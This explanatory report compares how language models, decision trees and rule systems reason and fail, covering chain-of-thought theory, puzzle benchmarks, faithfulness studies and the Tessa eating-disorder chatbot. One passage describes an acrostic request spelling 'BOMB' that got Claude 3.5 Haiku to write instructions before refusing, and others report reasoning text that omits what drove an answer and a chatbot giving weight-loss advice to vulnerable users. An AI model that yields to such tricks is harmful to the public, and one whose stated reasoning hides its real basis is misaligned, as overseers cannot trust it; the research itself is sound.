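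A model that must answer without writing out steps could find the combined effect of all the swaps by combining them in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds, and the number of rounds grows slowly as swaps are added. Computer scientists conjecture that, for rearrangements of five objects, no method can use a fixed number of rounds however many swaps there are. In principle, a model with 48 layers could combine far more swaps than any prompt could hold, but training may not teach it the pairing scheme.

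Writing out steps helps because each token the model produces enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so every layer can process it. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. They proved that a transformer of fixed depth can reproduce any circuit of T gates by writing T steps, one token per gate.

They also trained small transformers on random rearrangements of five objects. Some learned to write the running result after each rearrangement. Others were trained to predict the same running results at earlier positions but could not read them back. This second group mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5, and only the models that wrote their steps did well. Written steps also give a model more to learn from, but the second group had that extra information too, so it wasn't enough by itself. Adding numbers and taking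 the remainder after division by 7 suits parallel work, and on that task even shallow models that couldn't reread their results handled inputs of moderate length.

How much a model gains depends on how much it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of n tokens:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
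|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume a slightly modified transformer. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

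The proof of the last row uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Its program is a table of if-then rules, such as "if you are in state 3 and read a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 5". A transformer can imitate the machine by writing one token for each step. The transformer can't store the tape, so it has to reconstruct the symbol it needs. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, the model adds up all the past moves to find the machine's current position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads off the symbol written at that step. A network that works in parallel can therefore carry out any list of if-then rules, given enough room to write.

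Written reasoning is slow when some of the operations could be done in parallel. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares it with designs that feed a model's internal vectors back in without turning them into words. To compute (a + b) × (c + d), a model that writes needs three steps, one per operation. A model that reuses its vectors can do both additions in the first round and the multiplication in the second. An advantage of written steps is that the program can choose tokens at random, so the model can estimate some quantities by sampling when an exact count would be infeasible.

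### What written steps add on ordinary tests

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured the effect on three open models. Each model answered the same questions twice. In one condition it had to answer directly, usually in at most 32 tokens, and in the other it could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning first. The tests were GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The table gives the percentage correct, first without written steps and then with them:

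| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Written steps greatly improved results in mathematics but hardly changed them on tests that mostly require knowledge. Within GSM8K, the benefit grew with the number of calculations in a problem. Without written steps, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 54% of the problems with one calculation, 18% of those with four to six, and only one of the 14 with seven or more. With written steps, it solved more than 90% in every group. The difference was just as large when the names and numbers in the problems had been changed, so memorised answers don't explain it.

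The prompts are much too short for the theorem to explain this result. Kurtulush took the hypothesis from a related theorem about chains of dependent operations, which specifies when a model must fail. For Qwen 2.5 7B, failure is guaranteed only at prompt lengths that take more than 10³⁴ digits to write out, while the test prompts had a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. GSM8K problems also take only two to eight steps, and Qwen 2.5 32B has 64 layers. More likely, training hadn't given the models a dependable way to chain that many calculations within a pass, as with the chains of facts in an earlier section. The theorems still explain why writing out the steps is a natural remedy.

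The experiment also can't separate the effect of the written steps' content from the effect of extra computation, because a model that writes more tokens runs more passes. The flat results on MMLU and ARC-Challenge are hard to interpret, since the models may have seen some of the questions in training and had little room to improve. Nobody has explained why writing steps first made the smallest model so much worse at programming.

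### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

If written steps let a model follow any procedure, it should be able to follow a simple one for a long time. The Tower of Hanoi is a good test of this. The player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is short: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the others on top of it. But moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

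*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, collapses on larger puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but every model tested fell to near zero with roughly eight or more. Close to the point of collapse, the models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The Apple researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems and were poor at exact computation.

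Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus. Lawsen objected that models cut long answers short. One had listed some moves and then written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also objected that the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving impossible versions of a second puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. No solution exists with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk tower instead of a list of moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

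The objection about impossible puzzles was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version. They note that the models they tested mostly failed the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The objection about length is weaker. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks would fit within the 64,000-token limit, and the models failed on much smaller puzzles. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, so the models were making mistakes rather than deciding to stop.

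In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then removed the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position it had reached. The model still struggled from about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. However, on river puzzles that have a solution, the model reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Solution length is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

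Accuracy can collapse sharply as puzzles get longer without any sudden loss of reasoning ability. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the answer, it will solve 73% of five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles (0.99³¹, for 31 moves) but only 8% of eight-disk ones (0.99²⁵⁵, for 255 moves). *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a more developed version of this idea by asking for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks relabelled at random so that a memorised solution would be useless. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell much as the paper's formula for accumulating small errors predicted.

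This account probably explains much of the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues observed, but not all of it. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same move regardless of the number of disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. Random token selection alone doesn't explain the errors either, since DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed when it always chose the most probable token.

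By 2026, researchers were asking what models' written steps do, rather than whether models fail. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* examined two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss 20b and 120b, which solved about 95% of puzzles adapted from the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers found six recurring patterns in the models' text, including analogy, human-like planning, and systematic search. They then edited the models' checks of their own work. Correcting a faulty check or corrupting a sound one changed how often the final answer was right, so the checks were part of the procedure, not just commentary on it. The researchers also traced the checking to a small set of experts in the models' mixture-of-experts layers.

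These studies show that reasoning models of 2025 could write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, but could not carry out the same method step by step for hundreds of moves without making a mistake. The studies therefore don't support the claim that the models had no general method for the puzzle.

### Whether the text shows how the model reached its answer

In the earlier example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1 to add 36 and 59, although it had used a different method. It wrote that explanation after doing the sum. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can therefore affect it, but the question is how much it does.

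Higher scores with written reasoning don't settle whether the text itself causes the improvement. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that a model that writes more also computes more, so the improvement could come from the text, from the extra computation, or from changes in hidden activations that the text helps to organise. A decisive experiment would hold the amount of computation fixed and change only the text.

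Some evidence shows that a model's answer can be only loosely connected to the reasoning it writes. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to play noughts and crosses. Given a board with two X's, one O and six empty squares, the model wrote that there were two O's and one empty square, then chose the best possible move. It can't have worked out the move from that description. The forum post *the termination circuit how reasoning models stop thinking* reports that, for most of the GSM8K problems the small model Qwen3-1.7B solved, the answer was settled about halfway through the reasoning, and most of the later text made no difference to the result.

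*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) compared several models by measuring how much the activations at the written steps affect the answer. The effect was often concentrated in a narrow band of layers. Some models wrote plausible reasoning but hardly relied on it, and larger models didn't consistently rely on it more. Models trained specifically to reason showed stronger and more structured effects, which fits the gpt-oss result. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) likewise found that small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output attend strongly to their reasoning when they write the answer, although attention alone is weaker evidence than an intervention.

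Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, its explanation has omitted something that influenced the answer. Reasoning models mention such hints more often than other models do, but far from always. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that omits the hint can still help cause the answer. The researchers separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written steps, and found that the steps pushed the model towards the hinted answer even when they never mentioned the hint.

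People who read a chain of thought usually want it to be both causal, meaning that changing it changes the answer, and a complete account of how the model reached that answer. A text can be causal without being complete. The evidence that chains of thought are causal is fairly good for models trained to reason, at least on problems with many dependent steps. When the small transformers in the rearrangement experiment couldn't read their steps back, they did no better than chance, so their answers must have depended on those steps. When a model can answer without writing anything, as it usually can on MMLU, its explanation may have little to do with the answer. The evidence that the text is complete is poor in all these cases.

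### Programs and proofs

A language model doesn't have to carry out a long procedure itself. It can write a program, and the software around it can run the program on an ordinary processor and add the output to the prompt. Here is a program of the kind that Lawsen requested, in the language Lua:

```
function move(n, from, to, spare)
  if n > 0 then
    move(n - 1, from, spare, to)
    print(n, from, to)
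    move(n - 1, spare, to, from)
  end
end
```

The Tower of Hanoi program follows a literal if-then rule. If there are disks to move, it moves the smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the smaller ones back on top. For 15 disks, it prints all 32,767 moves. A model writing out those moves at ten tokens each would need about 330,000 tokens, any of which could be wrong, while the models in Lawsen's test used fewer than 5,000 to write the program. The model generates the program's text as it does any other text, but the processor running the program follows one branch at a time, as in a decision tree.

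Shojaee and colleagues object that results obtained with such tools show nothing about a model's own reasoning, just as a student's answers from a calculator show nothing about their grasp of integration. The objection is fair given what their experiment was designed to measure. But someone who needs the list of moves is using the whole system, including the tools, and that system does contain explicit rules.

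A program that looks correct can still contain a mistake. For mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean offers a stronger guarantee. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small, fixed program checks whether each step follows from the ones before it.

The chain of rules from the start of this report shows how that works. In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose `f` proves "if A, then B", `g` proves "if B, then C", and `a` proves A. Then `f a` is a proof of B, and `g (f a)` is a proof of C. If a model wrote `f (g a)` instead, Lean would reject it, because `g` takes a proof of B and `a` is a proof of A. Lean makes this check the same way however long the chain is.

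If a language model submits a proof of a new theorem and Lean accepts it, the proof holds however the model found it. The model may have followed a systematic plan, adapted a familiar argument or found the right construction after many failed attempts, and its written reasoning may or may not have reflected how it found the proof. Lean checks only the finished proof. It can't check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem, so people still have to check the statement.

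## How failures of language models differ from failures of decision trees

A proof checker is reliable because it applies the same small set of rules to every step. Fixed rules can still give bad results when someone sets a threshold badly, leaves out a case or enters the wrong number. A language model fails differently because it adds up many influences, so familiar wording or a prominent detail can outweigh the one fact that should determine the answer.

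### How trees and rule systems fail

A threshold can separate two nearly identical cases. Suppose a woman in late pregnancy has two blood pressure readings of 139/89 and a platelet count of 60,000, far below the limit. The preeclampsia tree stops at its second test and returns "no preeclampsia at present". Another woman has two readings of 140/90 and a platelet count of 99,000, and the tree returns "preeclampsia", though she may well be less sick than the first.

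The tree gives the same answer whenever it receives the same numbers, but a blood pressure cuff can give different readings for the same person. If readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 4, a woman whose true upper pressure is 138 will get a reading of 140 or more about 31% of the time.

A wrong input either changes the tree's answer completely or has no effect. The woman at 31 weeks had only one sign of organ trouble, a platelet count of 90,000. If a nurse typed 900,000 by mistake, the tree would return "gestational hypertension", and nothing else about her could correct that answer. The same error would not change the answer for a woman who stopped at the second test, because the tree never reaches her platelet count.

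Some cases don't fit any branch of the tree. The first test in the preeclampsia tree is how far along the pregnancy is, so there is no branch for a woman who gave birth last week, although the wider definition experts have proposed would cover her.

Conversation produces far more unforeseen cases than a medical form does. Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, led users through a fixed series of lessons with replies that its builders had written in advance. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 52,129 messages that 2,409 people sent Tessa between September 2019 and May 2020. The most common problem was that users sent replies that the rules didn't cover. When Tessa asked one user to commit to a month without "fat talk", the user typed "Haha". Tessa answered "Wonderful!" and suggested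 telling friends about the commitment. Another user, asked to list good things about themselves, listed only things they hated. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!"

Rules can also conflict. A decision tree avoids this because each test sends a case down exactly one branch, but Tessa's lessons ran on a company's platform that had its own keyword rules. In a lesson about negative body talk, a user wrote that they would move on and recognise that "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations". This was a good answer, but the words "hurting myself" triggered the platform's crisis module, which asked about thoughts of suicide. The user said no, and the conversation looped for ten more lines before the user wrote "I broke the bot" and left. Another user planned to "change the subject" the next time the topic came up, and a different keyword rule treated this as a command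 to leave the lesson.

These failures are frustrating but easy to trace, because the same phrase sets off the same rule each time and a reviewer can find that rule by reading the transcript. Chan and colleagues switched off the rule for "change the subject" but kept the crisis module despite its false alarms, since it might catch a real emergency. Changing one rule sometimes broke another. After the team added a reminder for people who hadn't entered an ID number, some users could no longer stop Tessa from messaging them. The team found the cause of that error, too, by reading more transcripts.

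### Familiar riddles with the trick removed

A language model can almost always produce a reply, because it can compute a probability for every possible next token whatever the user types. A characteristic error is to treat a new question as if it were a similar, familiar one.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Riddle Riddle* with 30 riddles from the internet. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. The researchers then changed a few words in each riddle to remove the trick. In the new version, the cowboy rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes after Sunday.

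Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, giving an answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. A hundred people also answered six questions each. The models were right on 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people were right on 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't one.

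The models differed greatly. The last column below comes from a separate memory test, in which each model received the first 40% of an original riddle and had to continue it word for word.

| Model | Correct on originals | Correct on altered versions | Originals recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
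| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. That would lower a 50% chance of solving the altered version to about 43%, so memory is only part of the explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it looked for a trick in an estimated 3% of its answers to altered riddles, compared with 78% for Claude. The study doesn't explain this difference.

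If a decision tree tested the cowboy's day of departure, changing "Sunday" to "Monday" would send the case down another branch. In a language model, the cowboy, the town and the closing question "How is this possible?" may all still make the memorised answer more likely, while only the word "Monday" makes it less likely. This explanation fits the mechanisms described earlier, but Fascendini and colleagues recorded only the models' answers, so their results can't confirm it.

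The wording "How is this possible?" doesn't alone account for the models' errors, because people read the same wording and mostly took it literally. Asking this about an ordinary event does seem to hint at a trick, and questions in this style on the internet usually have one. But the researchers accepted unexpected answers that were logically valid, such as that the horse was called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday.

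The comparison on the original riddles is less fair because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle but couldn't do the same for the models. This may make the models look better than people at solving riddles, but it doesn't affect the models' poor results on the altered versions.

### Whether extended reasoning helps

None of the nine models in the riddle study used extended reasoning. Their accuracy could be higher with it, since a model that writes out its steps might use the detail that the cowboy leaves on Monday. Similar tests suggest that reasoning reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

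*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on 97 well-known logic puzzles and on versions that the researchers altered to make the answer obvious. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, solved 87.6% of the originals and 74.2% of the easy versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%. GPT-4o, which wasn't trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 75.3% to 19.6%.

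The researchers then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting but the same logic. If the models had failed because the logic was too hard, this shouldn't have helped. Every model did better:

| Model | Easy version in familiar wording | Same logic in new wording |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 52% |

A language model's written reasoning can itself come from memory, and writing more steps doesn't help if they are the steps for a different problem. In 22 of the 97 easy puzzles, OpenAI's o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the one for the original puzzle.

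In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found the same error in eleven models, which they tested on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. Prompts that structured the models' reasoning improved the results, but the models still did worse than on the unaltered puzzles.

More recent results are mixed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition mathematics problems in 14 ways. The leading models lost little accuracy, while the average accuracy of open-weight reasoning models fell by as much as 55%. Nezhurina (2026) reports in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* that reasoning models clearly outperform other models on a simple puzzle about brothers and sisters, but that their accuracy still varies strongly when only the numbers change. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, solved 86% of the altered riddles without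 extended reasoning, so a transformer doesn't have to fail this way.

### Walk or drive to the car wash?

Language models can also get questions wrong that look easy. In examples from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Gemini and DeepSeek both recommended walking rather than driving to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car had to be there to be washed. The paper attributes such errors to "salience bias", in which a stated detail, here the short distance, outweighs an unstated requirement.

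A rule system could handle this with a single rule: if the errand needs the car, drive, whatever the distance. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested whether seven models behave as if they had such a rule. The researchers made each model answer immediately and calculated

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive),

where p is the probability of each answer. A score above zero favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

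If a model followed the rule, its score for the car wash would stay below zero and wouldn't change with distance. No model's score behaved this way. The models weighed the need for the car alongside distance, although that need should have decided the answer by itself. It lowered the score by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model, and the score still changed with distance.

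Suppose a model gives walking to a coffee shop 100 metres away a score of 5, and needing the car subtracts 3. Walking to a car wash at the same distance then scores 2, which makes walking e², or about 7.4, times as probable as driving. At 10 kilometres, suppose walking to the coffee shop scores −4. The car wash then scores −7, and the model correctly recommends driving, but it would also recommend driving to the coffee shop. If needing the car subtracted 6 instead of 3, the model would also be right at 100 metres, with a score of −1. It would still be adding up clues, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model has applied the rule.

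GPT-OSS-120B answered 16 of 18 prompts correctly across three scenarios of this kind, while the other six models together answered 9 of 108 correctly. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving. Changing the description of the goal that makes the car necessary had smaller and less consistent effects.

### How wording changes the answer

If an answer depends on a sum of clues, text that has no bearing on the correct answer can still change it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times in each of six conditions:

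| Text added to the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A description of the model's role | 0% |
| Details about the user, the car and where it is parked | 30% |
| An instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result | 85% |
| The instruction and the details | 95% |
| All of these | 100% |

Telling the model to organise its answer helped more than telling it where the car was. According to Jo, the instruction helped more because it makes the model write down the goal before recommending anything. This is plausible, because the model can then use the written goal as input when it chooses between walking and driving.

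Whether the remedy works also depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone produced 100 correct answers out of 100. Inside two longer prompts of the kind that commercial products use, the same instruction produced 0 and 6 correct answers out of 20. Every sentence in a prompt can affect how much influence the others have, whereas adding an unrelated rule to a rule base doesn't normally stop an existing rule from working.

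Changing the names in a logic problem can change how accurately a language model solves it, whereas a logic program treats names as interchangeable labels. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, GPT-4o had to pick the correct negation of a formula from four options. On medium-sized formulas, it was right 68% of the time when the formula used single letters and 47% when it used film titles. The effect varied between models, and on the largest formulas o1 did slightly better with film titles than with letters.

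### Inventing facts about a familiar name

When no rule could settle a question, MYCIN asked the user. A language model has no such step built in, and a plausible continuation of a question usually contains an answer, so the model has to learn from training when to decline.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about anyone by that name, and it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. When the researchers removed the question-and-answer format and had the model continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball".

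Circuit tracing suggests that the model declines by default. Features for "can't answer" become active whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Batkin, an unfamiliar name, features related to sport support naming a sport, but they have less influence than the features for declining. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". The circuit resembles a rule to decline unless the name is familiar.

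The researchers tested this by changing the activations. When they switched on the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model output a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes output words that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

This circuit can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact in question. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. Several of the features for familiar names and known answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the features for declining, so the model produced a plausible guess. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features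 strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a member of their team whose name was less familiar to it.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognising Karpathy and recalling one of his papers are partly separate processes, so one can succeed while the other fails. This explains why invented facts often concern real people and sound reasonable. A search for his papers in a database of papers and authors would either find an entry or return nothing.

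The account is incomplete because other parts of the model must also contribute to the decision. Switching on the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and many interventions worked only at strengths far above normal.

### A warning sign that appears too late

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a failure to refuse a dangerous request. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to combine the first letters of four words, which spelled "BOMB", and to explain how to make one. The model refuses such a request when asked directly, but here it wrote the word and a sentence of instructions before it stopped.

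The model spelled "bomb" without first recognising the word. Separate features each supported one letter, and nothing combined their results into the concept of a bomb. Even after the word was in the text, the features for harmful requests stayed mostly inactive until the model had written a phrase about making a bomb. A keyword rule would also have missed the request, since the user never typed "bomb", but it could have stopped the reply when the model wrote that as its first word.

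### Different answers to the same question

A decision tree that misclassifies a patient will do so again whenever it gets the same data. A language model may give a wrong answer once and a correct one the next time, even with random sampling switched off. This happens because the order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many requests it is handling, and changing the order changes the rounding errors.

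According to Thinking Machines Lab, a server may change the order in which it adds numbers depending on how many requests it has. When it has many, it can keep every processor core busy by giving each core a whole sum. When it has few, it may split a sum among several cores to save time. The result of a normal forward pass doesn't depend on the order in which cores finish, though people often blame that unpredictable order for inconsistent outputs. An operator could therefore reproduce an error by running the same set of requests again, but a user can't because they can't see the other requests.

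Small differences between replies can also grow, because once two replies differ by a word, each continues from different text. This is why the most common reply appeared only 78 times in 1,000 in the earlier test, which produced 80 different replies to one prompt.

### What happened to Tessa

Tessa's replies were all scripted until 2022, when Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI, according to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The chatbot gave her advice on losing weight, including a daily calorie limit.

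The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which had promoted Tessa, took it offline within 24 hours of receiving Maxwell's screenshots. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, reports that the shutdown came less than a week after NEDA announced plans to replace its human helpline staff with the chatbot. NEDA's chief executive said Cass had never told NEDA about the new feature. Cass's founder said NEDA's contract covered the feature.

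Maxwell pointed out that the advice might sound harmless to most people. It resembles ordinary diet advice and was dangerous because of who received it. The error may therefore be like the one in the car wash question, with common associations between food and weight loss outweighing the condition that should have ruled out the advice. This is only a guess without the model's activations or Cass's records.

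Tessa's scripted version had also given harmful replies. One user, asked to set a small goal for healthy eating, wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work. But someone had written all the scripted replies, so a reviewer could read them in advance and look for situations where they would be wrong, which nobody could do for the generated replies.

The two versions were less distinct than this suggests. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it included an AI algorithm. Chan and colleagues agree that it was a hybrid, since an algorithm sorted users' messages into positive, negative and unsure. But the article illustrates the resulting risk with the reply about "great qualities", which was a standard scripted line. The builders used the sorting algorithm to help prevent such replies.

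An earlier complaint shows that people can disagree even about the source of a scripted sentence. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders organisation reported that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass's founder said the wording came from the script. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the team that built Tessa, said her team hadn't written it. The sentence was easy to remove, but finding out who had added it would have required a record of changes to the script.

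### Failures, causes and traceability

The table includes arithmetic errors, which an earlier section linked partly to weak total support for the correct number.

| Failure | System | Cause | Can someone trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cases get different answers | Decision tree | They fall on opposite sides of a threshold | Yes, to one test |
| A wrong input changes the answer | Decision tree | No other clue can offset it | Yes, to one test, if someone notices the bad value |
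| An unsuitable reply to an unexpected message | Rule system | No rule covers the case | Yes, to the reply that the program used instead |
| One rule interrupts another | Rule system | Both respond to the same words | Yes, to the two rules |
| A memorised answer to an altered question | Language model | Familiar wording outweighs the change | Partly, by rewording the question |
| An ignored requirement | Language model | The requirement counts as one clue among many | Partly, by varying one clue at a time |
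| An invented fact | Language model | A familiar name suppresses the default of declining | Partly, by circuit tracing |
| An arithmetic error | Language model | The correct number gets too little total support | Partly, by measuring each neuron's contribution |
| A different answer on each run | Language model | Random sampling, or rounding that varies with server load | Yes, if the operator can recreate the conditions |

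## How failures can be predicted, checked for and repaired

Tracing an error helps only after somebody has received a wrong answer. A reviewer can find a small decision tree's errors beforehand by checking every answer it could give. Nobody can do that for a language model, so people who rely on one have to test a sample of its answers, estimate how it will do on the rest, and add safeguards for the errors that testing misses.

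### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Suppose a hospital requires that the preeclampsia tree never return "no preeclampsia at present" for a woman with a platelet count below 100,000. A reviewer checks this without patient data by looking for leaves with that answer, and finds one for women past 20 weeks who don't have high blood pressure. No test on the path to that leaf concerns platelets, so a woman with a low count can reach it, which proves that the tree breaks the requirement.

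The tree's five yes-or-no tests have 32 combinations of answers, but its six leaves cover them all. The leaf for pregnancies before 20 weeks covers 16 of them. A program can go through a tree with thousands of leaves in the same way.

Forests and boosted trees are harder to check than a single tree, because each answer depends on one leaf from every tree. A hundred trees with two leaves each have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A checking program can skip impossible combinations, such as one that requires a blood pressure both below 130 and above 140. But it can't check each tree separately, because the answer depends on the trees' combined output.

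Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved how hard it is to answer certain questions about a model's decisions. They considered models with yes-or-no inputs and compared a class of diagrams that includes decision trees with multilayer ReLU networks:

| Question about a decision | Trees and similar diagrams | Multilayer ReLU networks |
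|---|---|---|
| Could changing at most k inputs change the answer? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee the answer? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer inputs guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give a "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no known method is fast on every large model. Computer scientists believe that each problem in the right-hand column is harder than the one beside it.

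The first question is easy to answer for a tree. For the woman with the low platelet count, a program compares her test results with every path that ends in a different answer and counts the differences. Her results differ from the path to "gestational hypertension" only in the last test, so changing that one result would change the answer. A network has no list of paths to compare, so in the worst case a program might have to try a large share of the possible inputs. Thirty yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations.

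Barceló and colleagues also studied a single weighted sum with a threshold. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees its answer takes only polynomial time, so on this question the sum is easier to explain than a tree. But counting the ways to get a "yes" is as hard for the sum as for a whole network. All these results concern a computer's effort in the worst case, so they don't show that a particular network is hard to check or that a person would understand the result.

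### Conditions that don't matter

The path to a leaf correctly explains a tree's answer, but it can contain conditions that make no difference. The woman at 31 weeks met five conditions on the path to "preeclampsia": she was past 20 weeks, had high blood pressure, was below 160/110, had almost no protein in her urine, and had a low platelet count. The protein condition is redundant, because with more protein she would have reached the same answer one test earlier. A doctor who read the path might think the lack of protein supported the diagnosis.

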